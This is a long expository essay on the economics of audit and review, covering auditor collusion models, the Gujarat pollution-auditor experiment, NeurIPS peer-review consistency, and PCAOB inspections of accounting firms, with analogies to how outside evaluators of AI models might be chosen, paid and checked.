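Kofman and Lawarrée's 1996 model has two identical auditors and no honest outsider. Both auditors will take a bribe if it pays. Suppose the manager gains $100,000 by keeping a secret from the owner, who sends both auditors at once. If their reports differ, the owner rewards the auditor who told the truth and punishes the other. The manager can pay each auditor at most $50,000, so a reward and a penalty each slightly above $50,000 make honesty the better choice for either auditor, whatever the other does.

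Sending two auditors every time is expensive. If the second auditor is honest, the owner could in theory send them very rarely and make up for it with an enormous penalty. Kofman and Lawarrée found that this fails when the second auditor can also be bribed. If each auditor expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects to be punished, so even an enormous penalty doesn't deter them.

Suppose the owner sends a second auditor after one favourable report in ten, and pays the second auditor $90,000 for exposing the first. An auditor who does not know who came first, and who expects the other to collude, has about a 9 per cent chance of being second, so the prospect of the reward is worth only about $8,200. The manager can afford to pay each auditor about $90,900. It can also be stable for both auditors to be honest, but they and the manager all do better by colluding.

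The owner can remedy this by sometimes telling the second auditor that a colleague has already cleared the manager. An auditor who is told this knows that the first one took a bribe and can claim the reward for reporting it. Because the manager doesn't know what the second auditor has been told, a second bribe becomes too expensive, and the first auditor again has reason to fear the penalty. The scheme fails if the owner always tells the second auditor or never does.

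The model's scheme would be harder to run in practice, where a favourable first report may be correct or an honest mistake. Auditors can also sustain collusion if they talk to each other or deal with the same manager year after year. Both conditions are likely in a field with few qualified evaluators.

In the working-paper version of *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Kofman and Lawarrée found that the best contract with a self-interested external auditor was the same as with an honest one. Their *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) suggests that deterring every bribe may sometimes not be worthwhile. An owner who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to pay both kinds to refuse bribes, even though the honest ones would have refused anyway. Tolerating some collusion saves that money but weakens the deterrent.

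### Careful and careless first reviewers

An auditor who hides nothing can still fail the owner by not looking very hard. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) describes managers who pay the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. A second reviewer would have trouble proving such a deal, because the first reviewer has no evidence to conceal and appears merely careless.

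Even where nobody makes a deal, a second review changes how much care the first reviewer takes. Let H be the personal cost to the first reviewer, in blame or guilt, of a miss that nobody corrects. Let D be the cost of a miss that the second reviewer catches, and q the chance of that happening. A miss then costs the first reviewer, on average:

(1 − q)H + qD

Suppose a miss costs the first reviewer H if nobody catches it and D if a second reviewer does. Adding a second review then encourages the first reviewer to be careful if D is larger than H, and careless if D is smaller. For example, suppose H is $10,000 and the second reviewer catches half of all misses. If the second reviewer quietly corrects the file, and this costs the first reviewer only $2,000 in embarrassment, the average cost of a miss falls to $6,000. If the correction goes on the first reviewer's record and costs $30,000 in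 lost promotion, the average rises to $20,000.

D is likely to exceed H when the organisation traces each correction to a person and acts on it, or when harm from an uncorrected miss would take years to appear and nobody could link it to the reviewer. H is likely to exceed D when a miss would soon cause a public disaster that people would trace to the first reviewer. That reviewer has good reason to be careful when working alone, and may relax once someone else is there to catch mistakes.

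Filtering distorts these incentives. Misses never reach the outside reviewer, so q is zero and the second review exposes only false alarms. Screeners who face no consequences for false alarms can forward every doubtful file and leave the analysis to the outside reviewer. If false alarms embarrass them, they will forward fewer files and miss serious cases more often. An authority that judges its screeners by how often the outside reviewer agrees with them therefore rewards them for clearing difficult cases.

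Carelessness also does more damage when the reviews run in series, with the outside reviewer seeing only the cases the screen flags, than when they run in parallel. Suppose errors are independent and the outside reviewer's sensitivity is 90 per cent. If the screen's sensitivity drops from 80 to 60 per cent, the share of serious cases caught falls from 72 to 54 per cent in series, but only from 98 to 96 per cent in parallel.

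The outside reviewer may also put in less effort, especially after reading a confident first report. Two reviewers who each independently caught half of the serious cases would together catch 75 per cent, fewer than one careful screener who caught 80 per cent. Holding each reviewer separately responsible would make reduced effort less likely, as would secretly including some cases with known problems.

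### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

*Accounting's Big Lie*, an advocacy report from the Project On Government Oversight, criticizes the arrangement in which American companies choose and pay their auditors and can fire them. This arrangement can encourage leniency even without a bribe, because a strict report puts at risk next year's fee and any consulting work that the auditor sells to the same client.

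Suppose a client is worth $5 million in future fees, and a strict report makes the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave. Strictness then costs the auditor $2 million on average. But a lenient report might be discovered and drive away other clients. If that would cost $30 million and has a 5 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so leniency is more profitable for the auditor.

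Reputation would correct this if outsiders could easily judge the quality of an audit, but they usually can't. A flaw in an approved product may take ten years to cause harm, and even then the auditor can often blame the client for concealing the facts. The person in charge of the account may also earn a bonus for keeping the client, while the whole firm bears the damage to its reputation. And the companies under review decide whether to hire the auditor again, and some will prefer one known for being easy to work with.

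Regulators face the same difficulty. Immordino and Pagano (2005), in *Optimal Regulation of Auditing*, assume that nobody can observe audit quality and that enforcement costs money. In their model, the best legal standard is lower than the audit quality that would be ideal if quality were visible and enforcement were free.

The number of clients also matters. An evaluator with 50 clients of similar size can survive losing one, and a shortage of evaluators makes a lost client easier to replace. But if an evaluator depends on two or three large companies, as could easily happen in AI, offending one of them might threaten its survival.

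A company that can choose which report to publish is more likely to get a flawed product approved, even if every reviewer is honest and the fee is the same whatever the finding. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular flaw, and their errors are independent. If the company can consult all three and publish only the most favourable report, the flawed product has a 49 per cent chance of being approved.

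These incentives disappear when the reviewed party neither chooses nor pays the reviewer. A field experiment in Gujarat made this change for pollution auditors, and proposals for pooled funding would do the same for AI evaluators. If the fee were fixed but the company still chose the reviewer, it could pick the most lenient one. Paying reviewers for each problem they find could lead a reviewer able to manufacture evidence to frame an innocent manager or demand money for not doing so. Kofman and Lawarrée raise this possibility but leave it out of their model.

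### Proof, penalties and the supply of honest outsiders

Most of these models assume that a reviewer either has proof of a problem or has nothing. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, shows that results can depend heavily on this assumption. In her model, the frequency of audits makes no difference to the owner if a colluding auditor can conceal evidence but not forge it. If the auditor can also forge evidence, both the frequency and the accuracy of audits matter.

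Much professional review rests on judgement instead of proof. Competent surgeons can disagree about whether a colleague operated too late, as can evaluators about whether an AI model's behaviour in a test is a warning sign. Disagreement between two reviewers does not show that either took a bribe, or even that the first was careless. An authority that cannot tell collusion from honest disagreement will find it hard to justify ruinous penalties, and smaller penalties require more frequent checks to deter collusion.

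The most doubtful assumption in the 1993 model is that the owner can always hire an honest outsider for a price. Many experts have ties to the industry, and secrecy can exclude the rest. Kofman and Lawarrée give the example of America's tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, whose staff could not legally release tax returns outside the Treasury Department. When Congress investigated misconduct by the agency's senior managers, it recognised that bringing in outside auditors would be hard.

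A shortage of qualified evaluators has a similar effect. In the model, a shortage would only raise the fee, which an owner with enough at stake could pay. But if every qualified evaluator is busy, paying more mainly moves evaluators from one case to another, at least until new ones finish training. Companies will also learn that checks are rare, and the same evaluators will keep working for the same clients.

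## Experiments and follow-up studies of auditors, inspectors and referees

Economic theory predicts that auditors will be lenient when the companies they audit choose and pay them. Pollution audits are a good place to test this because a second team can repeat the measurements. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. They changed how factories got their auditors, then measured the auditors' honesty and the factories' pollution.

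### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, a factory with a high potential to pollute has to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the regulator.

The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But factories reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more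 than a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these repeat readings but not their timing. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

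Under the old rules, auditors reported 93 per cent of factories as within the legal limit for airborne particles, and most of the readings were just below it. When the colleges measured particles at these factories, 59 per cent of the readings were over the limit. Across all the pollutants, the results near the end of the second year were:

| | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to repeat measurements | Difference |
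|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules. This suggests that the auditors' honesty depended mainly on their terms of work, and that the experiment had not simply attracted more honest firms.

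Pollution also fell, though this result is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories had a record of violations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

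The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because honest reports put them at the greatest risk of penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of its responses to readings just above the limit. Honest audits may do much less good where nobody acts on the findings.

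The old system also made the supply of auditors look larger than it was, because a team that skips measurements can serve more factories at a lower price. Stricter checks may therefore reveal a shortage of reviewers. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the new scheme than it needed, but the scheme paid nearly twice the usual fee.

### Which part of the package worked

The experiment cannot show which of the changes made auditors more honest, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately. They also expected that some changes would not work without the others. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Repeat measurements would deter little if factories could still choose their auditors and reward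 the lenient ones.

Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at other factories. But the number of audit firms working under the new rules rose from 18 to 27 at the same time, and auditors had just seen how their first-year readings scored under the formula. Either could explain part of the jump.

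India has since adopted random assignment nationally, at least in part. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August, require it but leave fees to later guidelines. They put an agency in charge of monitoring auditors but don't specify repeat measurements. Another clause still mentions audits that the company assigns, so it is unclear how widely random assignment will apply. If the guidelines set fees below the cost of an honest audit, auditors may go back to inventing readings.

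Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund would also adopt just one part of the Gujarat package, and the Gujarat results do not show that this part would work without the others. A medical licensing board already chooses and pays its outside doctors, so the main part it could adopt is the repeat check, in which a second doctor would read a random sample of files.

Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI. A second team can rerun a test on the same model and compare the scores, but it cannot measure whether a developer's safety argument is sound the way it can measure a factory's smoke. Random assignment also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas a draw among three or four AI evaluators would often give a company the same one again. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they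 need time to learn a client's business, as AI evaluators probably would.

### Random and targeted inspections

Gujarat's regulator also sends out its own inspectors, but it has about 20,000 factories to watch. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the effect of more inspections by doubling the inspection rate for one group of factories, in an experiment that ran alongside the one on auditors. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, the extra visits went to factories in this group at random, so officials could not choose which ones to visit.

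The extra random inspections raised compliance only slightly. They found fewer extreme violators than inspections of factories that officials had chosen, so the officials evidently had some idea of which factories were worst. Since the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations, many of the random inspections probably gave factories little reason to change.

When officials chose which factories to inspect, half of the factories received less than one visit a year, while those officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of how inspections affect pollution. In the model's simulations, targeted inspections reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

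This is unusually direct evidence that a first-stage judgement can make scarce inspectors more useful, although the threefold figure comes from the model rather than a direct comparison. The judgement helped even though the regulator had poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

If the regulator switched a tenth of its targeted inspections to random ones, the same ratio implies that it would lose two-thirds of the benefit of that tenth, or roughly 7 per cent of the total reduction in pollution. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the regulator could give up its least promising targeted visits first. Officials would also learn more about the factories they seldom visit, and those factories would have more reason to keep their pollution down.

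American data suggest that ordinary inspections can have a sizeable effect. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions*, found that factories cut their air emissions by an average of 15 per cent after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. The inspections were not randomised, so if inspectors tended to arrive when emissions were unusually high, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

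Gujarat's officials, like a licensing board's analysts, had no stake in the result, so the experiment offers much less support for letting an AI developer decide which risks an outside evaluator should examine. That would be like letting factories choose which chimneys the inspectors visit. Officials could also learn from a factory's past readings, but a new AI model has no comparable history.

### Papers that medical journals turned away

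Leading medical journals filter papers in two stages. Editors first read all manuscripts and reject most of them without consulting outside referees (*desk rejection*). Editors are looking for excellent papers rather than serious problems, so a miss here is an excellent paper they reject. These misses are unusually easy to trace because authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere and other scientists can cite it.

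*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet*. Editors desk-rejected more than 700 of them. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared in other journals, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*.

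The editors generally made good decisions. The papers they accepted were later cited more, on average, than the ones they rejected. Among the rejected papers, those sent to outside referees were cited more than those rejected at the desk. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without outside review.

This result is not as bad as it sounds, because the 62 accepted papers made up only about 8 per cent of all those eventually published. If the journals had chosen those papers by lottery, they would still have had about a one in three chance of accepting none of the top 14. Editors also desk-rejected roughly three-quarters of all submissions, so desk-rejecting 12 of the top 14 is not far from what a lottery would produce.

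A lottery is a low standard for expert editors, though. Their judgement was useful on average, but there is no sign that it helped with the most exceptional papers, although the evidence is only 14 cases. If screeners of complaints or AI risks have the same weakness, they could do well on ordinary cases and still miss the rare ones that matter most.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of whether an editor was right. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* points out that papers in prominent journals attract extra citations because of where they appear, and that rejected papers come out later. Both effects make the editors look better than they were. Referees' comments may also have improved some rejected papers before another journal published them, which would make the editors look worse. The comparison also leaves out the 189 rejected manuscripts that never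 appeared in another journal. Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, quotes a passage from the study showing that it covered rejected manuscripts only if they were eventually published.

A licensing board could similarly follow doctors whose complaint files its staff had closed, and count later complaints, lawsuits and disciplinary findings. It would find fewer of its mistakes than a journal does, because a patient whose complaint is closed cannot simply take it to another board. If an AI developer's staff wrongly dismissed a risk, the mistake might be discovered only when the risk caused harm or an outsider happened to test for it.

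### Two committees for the same paper

Sending more cases to outside reviewers is worth less if their verdicts depend on which reviewer reads the case. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested for this by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed the 2014 experiment, which they had run as the conference's chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, reported the 2021 experiment.

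The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers in 2014 (26 per cent) and 203 of 882 in 2021 (23 per cent). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5 per cent in 2014 and 35 per cent in 2021. In 2021, authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 23 per cent figure counts these as agreements. Without them, the rate of disagreement rises to 27 per cent.

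Most of the agreement was on papers that both committees rejected. In both years, when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. In 24 cases in 2021, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

Many papers could reasonably have gone either way. When the conference asked senior reviewers about papers on which the 2021 committees had disagreed, 48 per cent of the responses called the paper borderline. The reviewer stood by the original decision in another 45 per cent, and thought the other committee was right in only 7 per cent. Showing reviewers each other's reports may therefore settle fewer disagreements than an authority hopes. If every paper did have a correct verdict, one committee would have been wrong each time they disagreed, so the committees would have been wrong at least 11.5 per cent of the time on average, and more often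 if they sometimes made the same mistake.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores in 2014 came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Their simulations suggest that adding reviewers makes decisions more consistent, but each extra reviewer helps less than the one before.

Disagreements over decisive errors were rarer. In 2021, the conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless the paper had a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. In four of the 203 disagreements, it rejected a paper for such a flaw after one committee had recommended it. That is a small share, but recommending work with a fatal flaw is the kind of mistake that matters most in a safety review, and a full committee of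 qualified people made it each time.

#### Choosing only a few cases

Decisions became more arbitrary when committees had to pick fewer papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what would have happened in 2021 if the conference had set its standard higher or lower:

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same figure if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
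| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

The bottom row covers papers the committees recommended for special attention at the conference. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, and they agreed on only three. These choices also depended on how widely a paper would appeal, so they may have been unusually subjective. Still, the results suggest that staff who can tell serious cases from trivial ones may be unable to rank the serious ones reliably, as they would have to under a much stricter screen.

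#### Ethics flags

Ordinary reviewers at the conference could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and specialist ethics reviewers then examined it. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same method gives 23 × 22 ÷ 3, or about 169 papers with an ethical problem, of which each set of committees noticed only about one in seven. The estimate is very rough because it depends on an overlap of three papers and assumes that every flag was justified and that all problems were equally easy to notice. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag. If they are right, clearer criteria for the screen might help more than extra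 specialists.

#### More reviewers, and agreement on the wrong answer

NeurIPS grew from 1,474 reviewers in 2014 to more than 8,000 in 2021, yet the committees did not disagree noticeably more often. The 2014 sample was too small to rule out a moderate change, but a field that is short of reviewers can apparently recruit many more without making its decisions much less consistent.

Consistent decisions can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree with each other but be useless. They therefore compared the 2014 scores with later citations. Among accepted papers, they found no significant relationship. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores had somewhat more citations, although one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

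Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Part of the contrast may arise because accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a relationship harder to detect. If the conclusion is right, it is mildly encouraging for licensing and AI safety, where reviewers look for defects instead of brilliance.

Reviewers in those fields also answer narrower questions than whether a paper deserves a place at a conference, so they may agree more often. But a formal rating system does not guarantee agreement. *Weighted Noise* examines American bank examiners, whose ratings affect how much banks lend. The examiners treated even relatively objective issues as matters of judgement, and gave too much weight to the more subjective ones.

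An authority can measure disagreement among its reviewers with fairly little extra work. The 2021 experiment added about 10 per cent to the conference's reviewing work. A licensing board could send a tenth of its externally reviewed cases to a second doctor who does not know about the first, and within a few years it would have a useful estimate of how often its reviewers disagree. An authority that reviews only a dozen AI models a year would get about one duplicate review a year from the same policy. AI evaluators would learn more by having two teams independently assess a sample of the individual tests and safety claims for each model.

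## Internal and external auditors in company accounts

External auditors rarely repeat everything that a company's own staff have already checked. They can build on that work, and professional rules set out when and how far they may do so.

Most large companies have an *internal audit department*, which checks that the company's records are accurate and its safeguards work, for example by comparing warehouse stock with the books. The *external auditor* is an accounting firm that examines the yearly accounts and tells investors whether they are fair in all material respects. At many American companies, it also gives an opinion on *internal controls*, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts.

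Congress established the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to write American auditing standards and inspect the external auditors of public companies. Every year, it inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects the rest at least every three years. The PCAOB answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Some proposals for AI auditing would create a similar overseer.

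### Which insiders an auditor may rely on

The American standard AS 2605, in *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, lists what an external auditor should consider when assessing internal auditors' competence and objectivity. Evidence of competence includes their education, professional certificates, supervision and the quality of their working papers. Objectivity depends largely on whom they answer to, so the external auditor checks whether the head of internal audit has direct access to the board of directors and whether the board oversees decisions to hire or dismiss that person. Internal auditors should also not audit departments where they recently worked or where their relatives hold important jobs.

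Many other countries use international standards, where the equivalent rules are in IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). These rules add a third test of whether the department works systematically and controls the quality of its own work. The external auditor may not use any work from a department that fails one or more of the three tests. Neither skill nor objectivity can make up for a lack of the other. Reporting to management instead of the board poses a significant threat to a department's objectivity unless other safeguards reduce it.

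Objectivity in this sense is a much weaker condition than independence. Employees can never be fully independent because the company pays them, so the rules limit how the external auditor can use their findings.

### What the auditor has to do personally

How much an external auditor can rely on internal auditors' work depends on the size of the amount, the risk of error and how much judgement the evidence requires. Suppose a bank has prepaid $2 million of rent and set aside $900 million for loans that may not be repaid. Internal auditors can check the rent against contracts and receipts, and under AS 2605 the external auditor may decide that no further testing is necessary. The loan figure is large and based on forecasts, so the external auditor can take the internal auditors' results into account but still has to test it directly.

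Even where reliance is acceptable, the external auditor has to check a sample of the internal auditors' work on important items. Under AS 2605, the auditor can re-examine items that the internal auditors examined or examine similar items that they did not. Re-examining the same items shows whether the internal auditors recorded them correctly. Examining different ones can also reveal whether they picked the easy cases. ISA 610 requires the auditor to re-perform some of the work. Neither standard specifies how much, whereas the Gujarat experiment fixed its repeat measurements at 20 per cent. An auditor short of time could therefore re-perform very little and still argue that it was enough.

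Some decisions always belong to the external auditor, including how likely the accounts are to contain a serious error, how large an error must be to matter, whether the tests were sufficient, and whether the company's estimates are reasonable. ISA 610 adds whether the company can assume it will stay in business. An external auditor can divide responsibility for an audit with another accounting firm, but not with internal auditors. The external auditor therefore has a reason to check the internal auditors' work, since nobody else will take the blame for a wrong opinion.

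Internal auditors can also temporarily help the external team, an arrangement called *direct assistance*. The IAASB bars them from making significant judgements in this role, and from work on high-risk items that needs more than limited judgement. They also may not help decide how far the external auditor should trust the internal audit department. The company must promise in writing not to interfere. Some countries prohibit direct assistance.

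The text of the American standard dates from the early 1990s, and the PCAOB adopted it in 2003 as an interim measure. The IIA, which represents internal auditors, has urged the board to prioritize revising the standard because the professional standards it refers to have since been replaced. The IIA's members would probably gain if external auditors relied more on their work, but the IIA is correct that the references are out of date.

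### What reliance saves, and why it is hard to measure

Pizzini, Lin and Ziegenfuss (2014), in *The Impact of Internal Audit Function Quality and Contribution on Audit Delay*, studied how long audits took at 216 organisations. They scored each internal audit department on its competence, objectivity, budget, and the quality and scope of its fieldwork. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Highlights of internal audit research* (2019), organisations with better departments finished their audits 3.1 to 3.9 days sooner. Where external auditors relied on work the internal auditors had done on their own, audits finished 4.1 to 6.6 days sooner. Direct assistance to the external auditors saved no time, perhaps because the internal auditors providing it need supervision during the busiest weeks of the audit.

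Companies may also pay more for an external audit when the external auditors distrust their internal auditors. Chen, Chung, Peters and Wynn surveyed the heads of internal audit at 420 companies on the New York Stock Exchange and got usable answers from 183. The Journal of Accountancy reports that 81 per cent of these companies gave internal auditors incentive pay. External audit fees were higher where that pay depended on the company's performance, especially if it came in shares. The researchers attribute this to external auditors trusting such departments less and so seeing more risk in the audit. That would be sensible, since an internal auditor who owns shares loses money by exposing a problem.

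Other evidence does not suggest that internal audit saves money. A New Zealand study, *Internal audit use, earnings quality and external audit fees*, found that companies with internal audit paid higher external audit fees. It found no significant relationship between internal audit and earnings quality, though its sample was modest. The researchers think that companies that care about good controls buy more of both kinds of audit.

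All these results are subject to a *selection problem*, because companies with good internal audit differ from other companies in many ways. Suppose half of all companies are well run and their audits take 60 days, while audits of the badly run half take 70, whether or not the company has a strong internal audit department. If 80 per cent of the well-run companies have a strong department and only 20 per cent of the badly run ones do, the average audit takes 62 days at companies with a strong department and 68 at the others. A researcher could then wrongly attribute the six-day difference to internal audit.

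Reliance makes the problem worse, because external auditors choose to rely on internal auditors where the books already look sound. The bias can also run the other way, because a complicated company may need both a large internal audit department and an expensive external audit, which would make internal audit look costly.

Researchers can adjust for measurable differences, such as size and industry, but good management is hard to measure. *Determinants and consequences of internal audit functions within colleges and universities* (2020) used a two-stage model. The first stage examined which American institutions have internal audit, with enrolment and endowment among the factors, and the second examined the consequences of having it. Such models are most convincing when they include a factor that affects whether an institution has internal audit but does not otherwise affect its accounts.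 Size and wealth are poor candidates because a rich university can also afford better accountants.

An experiment would be more reliable. An audit firm could rely on internal auditors' work in a randomly chosen half of a client's low-risk areas, test the other half itself, and then have a separate team re-examine both. The re-examination would also show how many errors the firm misses when it relies on internal auditors. Pizzini and colleagues' result concerns speed, and an auditor can finish sooner by accepting work that is wrong.

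### What inspectors find in the auditors' files

The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. It published the latest results for the six largest firms in August 2026. They come from inspections in 2025, mostly of accounts for 2024. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these figures:

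| Firm | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| These "Big Four" together | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

A company's accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. In one case in PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), Deloitte had not tested any controls over the prices that a consumer goods company used to record revenue in some of its units, and had tested too small a sample of sales in one unit. The prices may all have been correct, but Deloitte did not have enough evidence to say so. None of the three deficient Deloitte audits led the audited company to correct its accounts or Deloitte to change its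 opinion.

A clean inspection does not prove that the accounts were right, either. Inspectors look at only part of each audit. They see the auditor's file and the company's public statements, but have no direct access to the company's managers or books. If a company deceived its auditor with forged contracts, the file might look complete to the inspector too, just as a surgeon's records might look complete to a reviewer who doesn't know a page is missing.

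The rates also don't represent all of a firm's audits, because inspectors mostly choose audits they expect to be difficult. Of the 64 Deloitte audits, they chose 48 for their risk, 12 at random and 4 to study particular topics. Over 2024 and 2025, 12 of the 96 audits they chose for risk were deficient, compared with none of the 24 they chose at random. If the random audits had been deficient at the same rate, the chance of finding none among the 24 would have been only about 4 per cent. The inspectors therefore seem to have some skill at spotting weak audits, as Gujarat's officials did with dirty factories. But 24 clean audits are too few to show that weak audits are rare, since up to about 12 per cent of Deloitte's ordinary audits could still be deficient.

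### A sudden improvement and a weaker inspector

The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20 to 8 per cent in one year. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains the whole change. He calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent if the earlier trend had continued. He puts the odds that chance alone produced the fall at 1 in 14,000.

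Kramer suspects that the firms persuaded the PCAOB, or perhaps the SEC, to remove some of the inspectors' findings. A firm has 30 days to contest a draft report, and the process is confidential. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, while the latest four were dated across nine weeks, which could mean that some of them were in dispute. The PCAOB had also published an analysis of the previous year's improvement but had not commented on this much larger one. Kramer admits that his explanation is speculative.

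His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the rates could still have fallen because inspectors chose different audits. The PCAOB warns that its mix of audits varies and that results may not be comparable between years. BDO and Grant Thornton improved too, and the rates were already falling before the present board took office. Real improvement and softer inspection could both have contributed. Companies that employ the Big Four could find out more, because audit firms are free to show a client's directors the draft findings.

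The suspicion arises partly because the PCAOB has lost much of its political protection. The House of Representatives voted to abolish it in 2025, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, retired from EY in 2019 after forty years there, according to the SEC (2026). An audit regulator needs people who understand auditing, and most of them have worked for the firms it oversees, much as the FDA and drug companies want the same scientists.

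The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362 million, CFO Dive reported. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be about 12 per cent less than in 2025. In August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

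Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* explains that Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system for controlling quality. A good system could prevent errors in thousands of audits that inspectors will never review. But a firm can write excellent procedures and ignore them under pressure, and only the files show whether it did. If the PCAOB inspects far fewer files, the public will also lose its best measure of whether the new approach works.

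### Too few accountants and too few firms

American accounting firms were short of staff for much of the early 2020s, after years in which fewer graduates entered the profession. Relying on a client's internal auditors is one way to complete more audits with the same staff. Suppose an audit takes 10,000 hours, and internal auditors do 1,000 hours of the work. If the external team spends 300 hours assessing and re-performing that work, it saves 700 hours per audit and could handle about 7.5 per cent more audits of the same size.

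The gain for the profession as a whole is smaller, because internal audit departments need accountants too. They often recruit experienced people from audit firms, but struggle to attract them. Bartlett, Kremin and colleagues gave 93 experienced auditors descriptions of the same job under different titles. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the auditors were twice as likely to apply when the job was called an accounting position as when it was called internal audit. In another experiment, external auditors recommended internal audit more warmly to a mediocre student than to an excellent one. If these attitudes keep good people away, more departments will fail the competence test, and external auditors will have to do more of the work themselves.

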